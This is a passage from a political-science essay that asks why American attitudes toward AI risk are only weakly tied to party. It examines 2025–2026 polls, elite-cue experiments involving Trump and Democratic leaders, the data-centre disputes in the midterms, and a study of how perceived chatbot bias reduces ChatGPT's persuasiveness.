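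The inference is weaker than it looks because it depends on the results for the optimistic and balanced statements. A politician who wants to mobilize people against AI would use the pessimistic statement, which produced the largest rise in demand for intervention and did not reduce willingness to sign. It raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65, who vote at high rates, and by 5.1 points among people not in work, education or training. These two results are not independent, since the second group is so large that it must include many retired people, and testing this many subgroups will produce some effects by chance. But both results go against the paper's conclusion.

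There was no difference between left and right, but these readers had no party label to go on, and in Zaller's model people reject a message when they can tell that it comes from the other side. The result shows that arguments about AI and jobs don't divide left from right by their content alone, but not what would happen if Donald Trump made one of the arguments and a leading Democrat made the other. The fading of the effects also fits the model, since people think about a single statement only briefly, whereas a campaign repeats its message for months.

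Candidates in 2026 combined data centres, electricity rates and the cost of living into a single story, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) says opposition to data centres had changed the electoral landscape by August and drawn Trump into defending the industry. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8% liked them.

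It is harder to say whether the issue won anyone votes. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but Democratic voters were already more opposed to them and the party was having a good year anyway. The campaign suggests that politicians can use AI as an issue when they tie it to something voters already rank highly, such as their bills. It provides much less evidence on whether they would gain by talking about job losses, let alone human extinction. Levendusky, commenting on the spring results in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, disagreed with Battiston and colleagues and saw real rewards for whichever party could persuade the public that it had the right approach.

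### Could unstable answers hide a strong link?

If people make up their answers on the spot, the answers will be very noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. Perhaps views on AI are closely tied to ideology, but the surveys are too crude to show it.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same panel of people the same questions about four months apart, so we can estimate how much this matters. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the United States over the next ten years and 0.55 for building new data centres nearby.

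The standard correction uses reliability, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the AI answer × reliability of the ideology answer)

The AI answer has a reliability of 0.64, and I assume 0.85 for ideology, which people report more consistently. The square root of the product of these two figures is about 0.74, so noise would shrink the correlation between them by about a quarter. A true correlation of 0.20 would then appear in a survey as about 0.15, roughly the size of the link that Castelo and Ward found between conservatism and discomfort with AI in general.

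Instability in people's answers about AI can't make a strong link with ideology look like a weak one. A correlation of 0.49, like the one between ideology and views on gun control, would still appear as 0.36. For it to shrink to 0.15, the reliability of the AI answer would have to be about 0.11, which means people's answers in spring would barely predict their answers in summer.

The reliability figure of 0.64 is itself an estimate. Some people will really have changed their minds between March and June, which lowers the correlation between waves even though neither answer was wrong. This alone would make the answers more reliable than 0.64 and the true link even closer to the observed one. But people who remember their earlier answer, or who always choose the same end of a scale, make answers look more reliable than they are. The calculation also covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people interviewed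 twice, presumably because the others were unsure at least once and so had no clear view for ideology to predict.

So the link between people's politics and their view of AI really was weak, even after allowing for noisy measurement. But the low-salience explanation doesn't assume that noise is hiding a strong link. It predicts that a stronger link will form once people hear more about AI in party terms, and correcting for noise can't test that prediction.

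### Did sorting grow with attention?

Attention to AI rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but that alone was evidently not enough to divide voters by party. In Pew's surveys, concern at first rose about equally among Republicans and Democrats, and the gap between them later closed. This is consistent with Zaller's model if most of what people heard about AI was not associated with either party.

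The arguments over data centres in 2026 are a better test, because politicians took part. In August, a *PBS NewsHour* report carried by OPB described candidates, "especially Democrats", as taking up the issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that the share of Americans against having a data centre nearby rose by 12 points in four months, to 61%, while broader views of AI remained stable.

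The partisan divide did not visibly grow with it. The party gaps on AI's expected impact, regulation and data centres all narrowed by 2 or 3 points between the two waves of the Annenberg Public Policy Center panel. But the sampling error on such changes is roughly 7 to 10 points, so the panel could easily have missed a modest increase.

Another series of polls suggests the opposite. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a July poll by Politico and the research company Public First, in which 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33% of Trump's opposed a data centre within three miles of their home. Opposition had grown faster among Democrats. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) also shows that support has fallen since January, most sharply among Democrats.

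The two series differ in ways that could matter. Public First's began earlier, and it compared people by how they had voted. This leaves out non-voters, who tend to pay less attention to politics and so, on Zaller's account, should be less sorted by party. By the autumn, the partisan gap was larger on a question that mentioned politicians. Kiley and colleagues found that 75% of Democratic voters and 44% of Republican voters disliked officials who backed local data centres. There is no earlier reading of the same question, so we can't tell how much of that 31-point gap was new.

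The most direct test would be whether the party gap is wider among people who pay more attention. The Annenberg Public Policy Center breaks down its results by party and by how much people use AI, but not by party and awareness together. Its panel would also be too small to settle the question. Only about 270 of its Democrats and Republicans had heard little or nothing about AI by the summer, so the party gap among them would have to differ from the gap among everyone else by about 18 points to stand out from sampling error. People who have heard a lot about AI also don't necessarily follow politics.

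One result counts against the idea that AI is too remote from most people's politics for party to matter. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but the gaps for immigration, inflation and the economy were only about 10 points wider. It corresponds to a phi of about 0.66, far above anything in the polls on AI itself. The question measures what people think of Harris and Trump much more than what they think of AI, and 24% answered that the two would have done about the same, the highest share for any area. Still, partisans readily gave partisan answers about AI when the question named each party's candidate.

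## Have party leaders given voters a clear position to follow?

When a question about AI named Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, partisans' answers split along party lines. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a position taken by a politician or party that shows followers where their side stands. If people get most of their views on new issues from such cues, the weak party divide on AI could simply mean that leaders haven't given clear ones.

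### How cues divide the public

*Follow the Leader?* (Lenz, 2012) argues that when Democrats and Republicans disagree about an issue, it is often because people have adopted their party's view, rather than chosen the party that shares theirs. Lenz compared people's views before and after upheavals such as campaigns, wars and disasters. Even when an issue became prominent, voters rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them on it. Often they had already picked a politician and then adopted that politician's position. Researchers can distinguish these two processes by interviewing the same people repeatedly, but not from a single poll, because both produce the same correlation between opinion and vote.

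Party leaders can divide voters on AI along party lines only if the two parties' leaders take different positions and their followers hear about those positions and adopt them.

Trump's habit of taking both sides of an issue gave researchers an unusual chance to measure how far people follow a party leader. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used real statements by Trump, some liberal and some conservative. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, they surveyed 1,300 Americans and randomly divided them into three groups. One group answered policy questions that didn't mention Trump. Another learned that Trump had taken the liberal side, for example by supporting a minimum wage above $10 an hour, and the third learned that he had taken the conservative side. Many people moved toward whichever position they heard Trump had taken. Strong Republicans,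 people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics moved most. Conservatives became more willing to support a liberal policy when they heard that Trump supported it.

*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (Barber and Pope, 2023) repeated the experiment with 978 people and 20 issues. Before the 2018 midterms, respondents rated how much they cared about each issue. After the election they gave their positions, scored as 1 for liberal, −1 for conservative and 0 for "don't know". The researchers randomly paired each question with a liberal Trump cue, a conservative Trump cue or no cue. The table shows how far the cues moved Republicans.

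| How much the person cares about the issue | Liberal Trump cue | Conservative Trump cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | +0.32 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Very much | +0.22 | −0.18 |

A shift of 0.22 is equivalent to 11 in every 100 Republicans moving from opposing a liberal policy to supporting it. That is a large effect for one sentence in a survey, though most people would not change their position. The differences between the rows are less certain because the margins of error overlap. Taken at face value, the differences suggest that Republicans who care little about AI would follow Trump more readily towards regulation than away from it.

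Barber and Pope found that how far people followed Trump depended on how much they personally cared about an issue, but they found no effect from the issue's importance to the public as a whole. AI's low place in national rankings of issues is therefore a poor reason to think that voters would ignore a cue about it.

People also weigh party cues against what they already think. Democrats split roughly evenly over the Keystone oil pipeline in one poll, and many disagreed with their party's leader, according to LSE's *Voters are less likely to be influenced by their party’s position* (2017). In *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, a large experiment on 24 issues, cues from Trump or Joe Biden often changed their own partisans' views more than arguments did. But the arguments worked just as well on people who had heard their leader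 take the opposite side. A warning about AI's dangers could therefore still persuade Republicans even if Trump came out clearly against regulating AI.

In a study described in NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about the policy, but encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Surveys that brief respondents on AI before asking their views may therefore show less party influence than exists outside the survey.

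### Republican leaders

According to *How New Issues Become Polarized*, AI policy began without established party positions, settled coalitions or an agreed definition of the problem. People promoting AI legislation used this freedom to recruit credible supporters from both parties, especially academics, and to describe the problem in ways that did not provoke a partisan reaction.

The Republican Party first gave voters a clear position on AI when its 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Many Republican voters did not share this position. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024), an article on a poll from that July, reports that 43% of Republicans favoured repeal, 20 points more than among Democrats. Trump had also suggested that environmental rules would hold AI back by limiting its energy supply. Only 33% of his voters wanted to ease regulation of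 power generation for AI, while 37% opposed this and 30% were unsure.

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration opposed regulation in its AI Action Plan that summer, arguing that it would stop the United States from dominating AI, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But Republicans in Congress did not keep to this position. Their budget bill that year included a provision to limit state regulation of AI for ten years, according to Government Technology. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, on an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee.

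Barber and Pope cite an experiment by Hill and Huber (2019) in which people who learned how each party had voted on a bill moved towards their own party's side. Learning about the 99–1 vote would have given partisans very little reason to divide, because both parties were on the same side.

Republican leaders tried again later in 2025 to attach a block on state AI laws to a bill that Congress had to pass, and failed again. In an executive order that December, Trump told two officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. One was David Sacks, an AI investor who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) present the order as a response to the two defeats in Congress.

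Other prominent Republicans were attacking the industry. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said in September 2025 that AI was working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth". The following month Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws and pushed unsuccessfully for an AI "bill of rights". The Trump administration told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill there. Politico's *Poll* (2026), which reports both state disputes, quotes Dean Ball, who led the writing of the AI Action Plan, as saying that Republican voters mostly don't accept that having no regulation would be best.

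Blackburn's position shows how hard it was to tell where the party stood. After leading the Senate vote against the ten-year limit, she released a large federal proposal called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Its full name refers to eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos", the usual argument for overriding state laws. A Republican who knew only the bill's name could reasonably have thought Blackburn agreed with the president about overriding those laws.

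Trump's position became harder to read in 2026. On 2 June he signed an order asking developers to let the government review their models for security risks, but he left participation voluntary. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports an AI Policy Institute poll the following week in which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans wanted a formal government review before developers could widely release the most advanced models. A Republican could believe that either answer matched Trump's policy, since he had just asked for reviews but declined to require them.

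By August Trump was defending the data-centre industry against its local opponents, and in late September he signed an accord with AI companies on voluntary safety commitments. These positions are compatible, because a president can want rapid development, light federal rules and some testing. But voters who heard about only one of them could form very different ideas of where Trump stood.

### Democratic leaders

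Democrats began with the clearer record of supporting regulation because Biden had issued the 2023 executive order, but their congressional leaders sought agreement with Republicans. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called his plan for AI legislation the SAFE Innovation Framework, a name that appeals to both sides of the argument.

Democrats have since taken several different positions. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would halt construction of AI infrastructure to give the government time to require reviews of AI products. The Star-Telegram, citing a press release from Sanders, reports that the bill would also give the public half-ownership of the largest American AI companies through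 a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund).

Democrats who govern places where the industry matters have been more cautious about regulating it. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, and he signed a lighter law the next year. Voters who consider themselves loyal Democrats could disagree about whether the government should own half of OpenAI, depending on whether they take their cues from Newsom or Sanders.

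Losing the presidency made it harder for Democrats to send a single message, because no one in the party now has the authority over its voters that Trump has over his. But voters can also infer their party's position from what its opponents do. In a January 2026 poll by Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group critical of large technology companies, 54% of voters said the Trump administration was too close to Big Tech and often put the industry's interests first, while 26% disagreed. A Democrat who dislikes Trump could conclude from this perceived closeness alone that being a Democrat means distrusting AI companies.

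Opinion of AI companies has divided by party in a way that fits this account. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans viewed them about equally well in 2024, according to the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations. By 2026 Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less so. This change coincided with a new administration that promoted AI. But the companies and their products also changed over those two years, so we can't tell how much of the change in opinion was due to party cues.

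### Where voters thought Trump stood

*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked people what their own priority on AI was and what they thought Trump's was.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump most prioritizes innovation | 63% | 42% | 60% | 55% |
| Trump most prioritizes safety | 3% | 28% | 9% | 13% |
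| Not sure which Trump prioritizes | 34% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| My own priority is safety | 80% | 73% | 77% | 76% |
| My own priority is innovation | 10% | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 15% | 19% |
| Disapprove | 86% | 18% | 50% | 52% |
| Not sure whether I approve | 10% | 42% | 36% | 29% |

Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to be unsure of Trump's priority, but they agreed less about what it was. Among those who gave an answer, about 95% of Democrats said innovation, compared with 60% of Republicans. Trump's supporters, the people most likely to follow him, therefore had a less clear picture of his position than his opponents did.

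The experiments give a rough idea of how much this confusion could matter. Suppose that thinking Trump favours innovation makes Republicans 9 points less likely to support a safety rule, and thinking he favours safety makes them 11 points more likely to. Barber and Pope found effects of these sizes among Republicans who cared very much about an issue, if we treat safety as the liberal side. With 42% of Republicans thinking he favours innovation and 28% thinking he favours safety, Republican support for the rule would fall by less than 1 point overall. If every Republican thought he favoured innovation, it would fall by 9 points.

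Some Republicans probably inferred Trump's position from their own. People tend to assume that politicians they like agree with them, so a Republican who wants safety may suppose that Trump does too. Confusion about his position would then be a result of people's views as well as a cause of them. It would still slow partisan sorting, since these voters would feel no conflict between their opinion and their loyalty.

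But confusion can't be the whole explanation. Only 18% of Republicans put innovation first themselves, so more than half of the 42% who thought Trump put it first didn't share that priority. They had, in some sense, received the cue without adopting it. The poll can't show how many of them would have favoured safety even more strongly without that cue.

Unusually for a question about a president, many people were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance overall and none were unsure, but on AI policy 40% approved and 42% were unsure. The party gap in approval was therefore 36 points on AI, compared with 73 points overall.

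The published results don't identify the pollster or sponsor. Their description of the sample closely resembles the one in the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) has the same layout and similar wording, so the resemblance doesn't show who ran the September poll. Both organisations want tighter control of AI. A sponsor with that aim might like a question that makes people choose between innovation and safety, because few will choose against safety. It is harder to see how such a sponsor would gain from Republicans being confused about Trump.

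The poll also came about two weeks before the accord with AI companies, and the accord could have changed the answers. Polls from early October suggest that voters remained unimpressed. Most thought that neither Trump's administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos survey quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a majority disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and many trusted neither party with the issue or were unsure which to trust.

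Voters seem to have had trouble telling the parties apart on AI more generally. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 24% thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same job on regulating AI, compared with only 7% on immigration, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. Polls in September 2026 gave conflicting results on which party voters trusted more on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic one.

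### A cue that Republicans did not follow

Trump's position was clearest on whether states should be free to make their own AI laws. The best evidence on how Republican voters responded is Toscano and Stone's survey of almost 6,200 registered voters for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They concentrated on five Republican states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and the swing state of Michigan, and added a national sample. They published the results in January 2026, a few weeks after Trump's order.

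Nationally, 62% of respondents agreed that states should be "free to regulate" how businesses and households use AI. Support for regulating AI companies was strong among both Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned respondents, grouped by their 2024 vote or, if they hadn't voted, by their ideology.

The institute has campaigned against blocking state laws, a policy known as preemption, and says that it tried to word this survey neutrally. As evidence, Toscano and Stone report that several respondents complained of a bias in favour of AI. This is weak evidence, because people who hate AI are especially likely to leave an angry comment. "Free to regulate" is also an attractive phrase, and the question behind the 62% result left out the main argument on the other side, that companies would face 50 different sets of rules. The Tech Oversight poll included that argument, although its sponsor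 is hardly neutral either. It offered a choice between letting states "address local needs and concerns" and prohibiting state laws so that companies wouldn't face a patchwork. The result was similar, with 57% for state laws, 24% against and 18% unsure.

In an experiment, Toscano and Stone also asked each respondent whether a stance on AI would make them more or less likely to vote for their district's Democratic or Republican candidate in 2026, choosing the party and the stance at random. The three stances were support for making AI companies liable for harm to children, for limiting state regulation of AI, and for speeding up permits for power plants to supply data centres. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, among both Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned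 voters. It did not hurt Republican candidates in other states, and Republican-aligned voters in Democratic states even favoured those who supported the limits.

If Republicans were simply following Trump, those in his strongest states should have been the least likely to punish candidates for agreeing with him. Many may not have known his position, though, and the survey doesn't report whether they did. Some differences between groups will also be due to chance, because the groups are small. Dividing the sample by the candidate's party, the stance, the type of state and the respondent's politics creates 36 groups, with an average of about 170 people in each and probably far fewer in Democratic states, where the researchers did not take extra samples.

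The experiment is about candidates losing votes over their positions, which Lenz found rarely happens. People readily tell a pollster that a stance would change their vote, but in an actual election they may have many other reasons to stay with their party. The experiment also measured voting intentions rather than opinions about AI, so it can't show whether a candidate's stance would change a supporter's mind about AI.

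The survey also showed voters quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. An attack on AI by Hawley, the Republican critic, won 44% agreement. A call by Sacks, the Republican adviser, to cut red tape and build as much AI infrastructure as possible won 35%, and a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation won 32%. Republicans might prefer Sacks's statement to Hawley's if they were told that Trump endorsed it, but the survey didn't test this.

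### Local officials

Politicians usually divide along party lines before voters do, so a split among officials could be an early sign of one among the public. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

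| Officials who thought government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Party gap | +32 | +16 |
| Phi, assuming parties of equal size | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The gap halved because Republican support rose by 25 points and Democratic support by 9. With overall support at around 76%, the parties could still have been 48 points apart, so the gap did not narrow simply because Democratic support was near its maximum. Between the surveys, the share of officials expecting AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative also rose from 35% to 55%.

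These officials already disagreed about regulation in 2022, before national leaders had said much about AI. They probably applied their existing views of government to AI. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans held similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits but differed over what to do about them. Democrats were more supportive of many policies, including higher corporate taxes, wage subsidies, audits of AI used in hiring, and rules to ensure that AI systems are safe and fair.

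Voters can split by party on regulation even if party leaders have given them no position on AI itself. This would explain why 2023 polls found Republicans more worried about AI than Democrats but less supportive of a new federal agency to control it.

The officials were poorly placed to give voters a cue. Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years. Few voters learn what officials such as township trustees think about AI. The surveys are more useful for showing what politically active partisans believed before their national leaders took sides. They also show that a sudden rise in attention to AI can bring the parties closer together.

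### The missing experiment

The most direct test of the cue explanation would be to tell randomly chosen voters that Trump or leading Democrats support a particular AI policy, then compare their opinions with those of voters who were told nothing. No such experiment on AI appears to have been published.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes fairly close to testing how voters respond to a party's position on AI. The study randomly assigned Americans to read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. Participants then answered questions about whether regulation should focus on safety or innovation, and whether governments should immediately stop the development and use of powerful AI systems. Among 1,477 respondents who mostly liked the Republican Party and disliked the Democrats, 41% supported stopping development and use. But learning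 that a party has misused AI doesn't tell people which policy it supports, so a Republican who reads about a Democratic deepfake still doesn't learn what Trump thinks about regulating AI.

Polls that mention Trump to every respondent can't show whether his name changes their answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026. One question described Trump as able to "sit across the table from China" and force it to accept American rules on AI. Every respondent got this description, so there was no comparison group.

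Republicans may have been more willing to give the government power over AI under Trump than under Biden. When the same survey asked how the federal government should approach risky AI systems, 50% of Republicans chose a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for new drugs, and 41% chose requiring the government to approve systems before release. In July 2023, under Biden, only 41% of Republicans had supported regulating AI like drugs. But the 2026 question offered "neither" as the only alternative to the two kinds of review, which would have raised support whoever was president.

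If Trump's name moved Republicans' opinions on AI by 0.22 on Barber and Pope's scale, a proper experiment with only about 260 Republicans in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. This assumes that opinions on AI vary about as much as opinions typically do on such a scale. Researchers could start by putting Trump's name on the statements about AI and jobs that Battiston and colleagues attributed to a politician with no party.

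## Do the arguments about AI divide each side against itself?

Even a party leader who wanted to send voters a clear signal on AI would have to choose between things the party's own supporters care about. A Republican may fear that AI will take jobs and harm children, but also want the United States to beat China and keep its government small. A Democrat may dislike the power of technology companies and the electricity their data centres use, but also hope that AI will help to cure cancer. Perhaps attitudes to AI risk are only weakly linked to left and right because AI raises many considerations at once, and these conflict within each side.

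Political scientists use the word "frame" for a way of describing an issue that emphasizes one consideration. A frame is cross-cutting if it appeals to both sides or divides one side internally. If the frames used for AI are cross-cutting, the party gap should depend heavily on which considerations a survey question mentions, and some frames should worry Republicans more than Democrats.

### Expected harm in thirteen areas

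The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its panel what impact AI would have on thirteen areas of life over the next ten years, covering seven areas in February and March 2026 and the other six in June and July. The table shows the share expecting a somewhat or very negative impact.

| Area | Survey | Democrats expecting harm | Republicans expecting harm | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
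| Environment | Summer | 58% | 37% | +21 |
| Employment and jobs | Summer | 66% | 50% | +16 |
| The economy | Spring | 45% | 30% | +15 |
| Household utility costs | Spring | 45% | 31% | +14 |
| Education and skills | Summer | 46% | 33% | +13 |
| Accuracy of online news | Summer | 57% | 45% | +12 |
| Government services | Spring | 37% | 26% | +11 |
| Privacy and data security | Summer | 74% | 65% | +9 |
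| Children's safety online | Summer | 66% | 57% | +9 |
| Creative arts | Spring | 49% | 40% | +9 |
| Competition with China | Spring | 47% | 40% | +7 |
| Mental health | Spring | 52% | 46% | +6 |
| Medical research | Spring | 17% | 13% | +4 |

Whether people expected harm depended much more on the subject of the question than on their party. Among Republicans, the share expecting harm ranged from 13% for medical research to 65% for privacy, and among Democrats from 17% to 74%. The widest party gap was 21 points, for the environment, which gives a phi coefficient of only about 0.21. The three smallest gaps could be due to chance.

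But Democrats were more pessimistic in all thirteen areas, though the size of the gap varied. If some arguments about AI worried Republicans more and others worried Democrats more, Republicans should have been more pessimistic in at least a few areas.

The list leaves out some likely Republican worries, such as political bias and religious objections. The party gap averaged 11 points across the thirteen areas, but on AI's impact on the country as a whole it was only 7 points in spring and 5 in summer. The gap may be smaller on the overall question because Republicans have worries, or Democrats have hopes, that the list doesn't cover, though sampling error could also produce a difference of this size.

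How much people use AI divides both parties internally. In the summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. This difference barely separates the parties, because a third of each party are heavy users. People who dislike AI presumably avoid it, so the difference doesn't show that using AI makes people like it. Cousens, Smith and Russell (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, also found that opinions of AI differed most by gender and age.

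### Jobs, children and human control

Some goals for AI policy have wide support in both parties. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said the government's approach to AI should give high importance to keeping AI under human control, protecting American workers and promoting innovation, though Democrats were more likely to think AI was developing too fast.

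About 8 in 10 adults rated human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competing with countries like China, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important without saying which they would give up.

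A question about goals can also make an argument look less partisan than it is. Few people in either party would call protecting workers unimportant, but Democrats are more likely to think that workers are in danger. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Among people who work, the shares were nearly half of Democrats and about three in ten Republicans. Gallup found no such gap in its 2024 and 2025 panel, but it asked how likely people thought they were to lose their job, not whether they worried about it.

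A study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, described in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), also found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides in North America. It concludes that politicians could easily exploit them.

Still, half of Republicans expect AI to harm employment and only 16% expect it to help. Fear of job losses may cross party lines because a Republican could want to protect jobs from AI without accepting the left's usual remedies, such as a larger welfare state. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which workers watched videos of AI doing the main task of their occupation. The videos changed support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for traditional redistribution.

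Arguments about jobs can also give one person reasons on both sides. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the balanced statement made people more likely to mention job losses, but it also made them 2.9 points more likely to make a pro-market argument. The pessimistic and optimistic statements each had more effect on people who had started out with the opposite view of AI, and hearing the case for each side brought opinions closer together.

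Children's safety is perhaps the easiest argument for both parties to accept. Majorities in both parties expect AI to make children less safe online, and only 7% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans expect it to make them safer. Politicians also find it hard to argue against protecting children. This may be why supporting liability for AI companies helped candidates of both parties in Toscano and Stone's experiment.

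Fear of losing control of AI isn't obviously left-wing or right-wing, since it involves no transfer of money between groups and no familiar moral dispute. It is also widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People were much more worried, though, about other people using AI to do harm, and that worry can easily become partisan once someone says who those people are.

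### The environment and the power of companies

The environment is the most partisan of the thirteen areas in the Annenberg results, probably because Democrats and Republicans were arguing about it long before AI. But AI seems to be one of the less partisan environmental issues. In a 2025 poll described in *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry in the poll, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

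Local data centres may help explain this. Republicans who don't worry about greenhouse gases can still worry about their electricity bills, and nearly a third of Republicans expect AI to have a negative impact on household utility costs. Cousens and colleagues found that the most appealing approach to building data centres protected consumers from both the costs and the environmental consequences.

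Objections to the power of AI companies could come from the left's suspicion of large corporations or the right's suspicion of Silicon Valley. Hawley's attack on AI in the name of the working man would fit in a speech by Sanders. There is little direct evidence on voters, however, and the Annenberg list has no question about company power. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, all three statements slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up large technology companies, including the one that praised AI.

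Anger at AI companies could also become partisan if voters come to associate the companies with one party. According to DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), left-wing organisers have responded to political donations by AI companies and their executives with QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

### Bias and "woke AI"

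People on both sides complain that AI is biased, but they mean different things by it. Ocasio-Cortez warned in 2019 that computers would automate human prejudice. Trump has often called AI "woke", and in July 2025 he issued an executive order to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government. Complaints about bias could therefore raise distrust on both sides without producing a party gap.

The tone of the news doesn't predict which party is more worried either. PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* reports 2023 research that found more negative coverage of AI in liberal outlets than in conservative ones. In Pew's August 2023 survey, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats.

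DiGiuseppe and Robison tested what happens when people hear that a chatbot favours the other party. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans through Prolific who each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one of these beliefs for three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to change the person's mind without making up evidence.

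Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

- One group read nothing.
- One read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a direction.
- One read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party.
- One read the same claim along with facts suggesting that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sided with that party. Republicans saw a photograph of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, and Democrats saw one of Altman with Trump.

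Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the warning that included Altman, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller change. Of the people who read this warning, 22% completely abandoned the belief, compared with 34% of those who read no warning. Those who read the warning also wrote more and argued back more during the conversation.

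Democrats and Republicans reacted to the warnings in much the same way. The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who read no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warnings largely closed that gap by making Democrats suspicious too. If Democrats hear that chatbots lean right as often as Republicans hear that they lean left, both parties could lose trust in AI at about the same rate.

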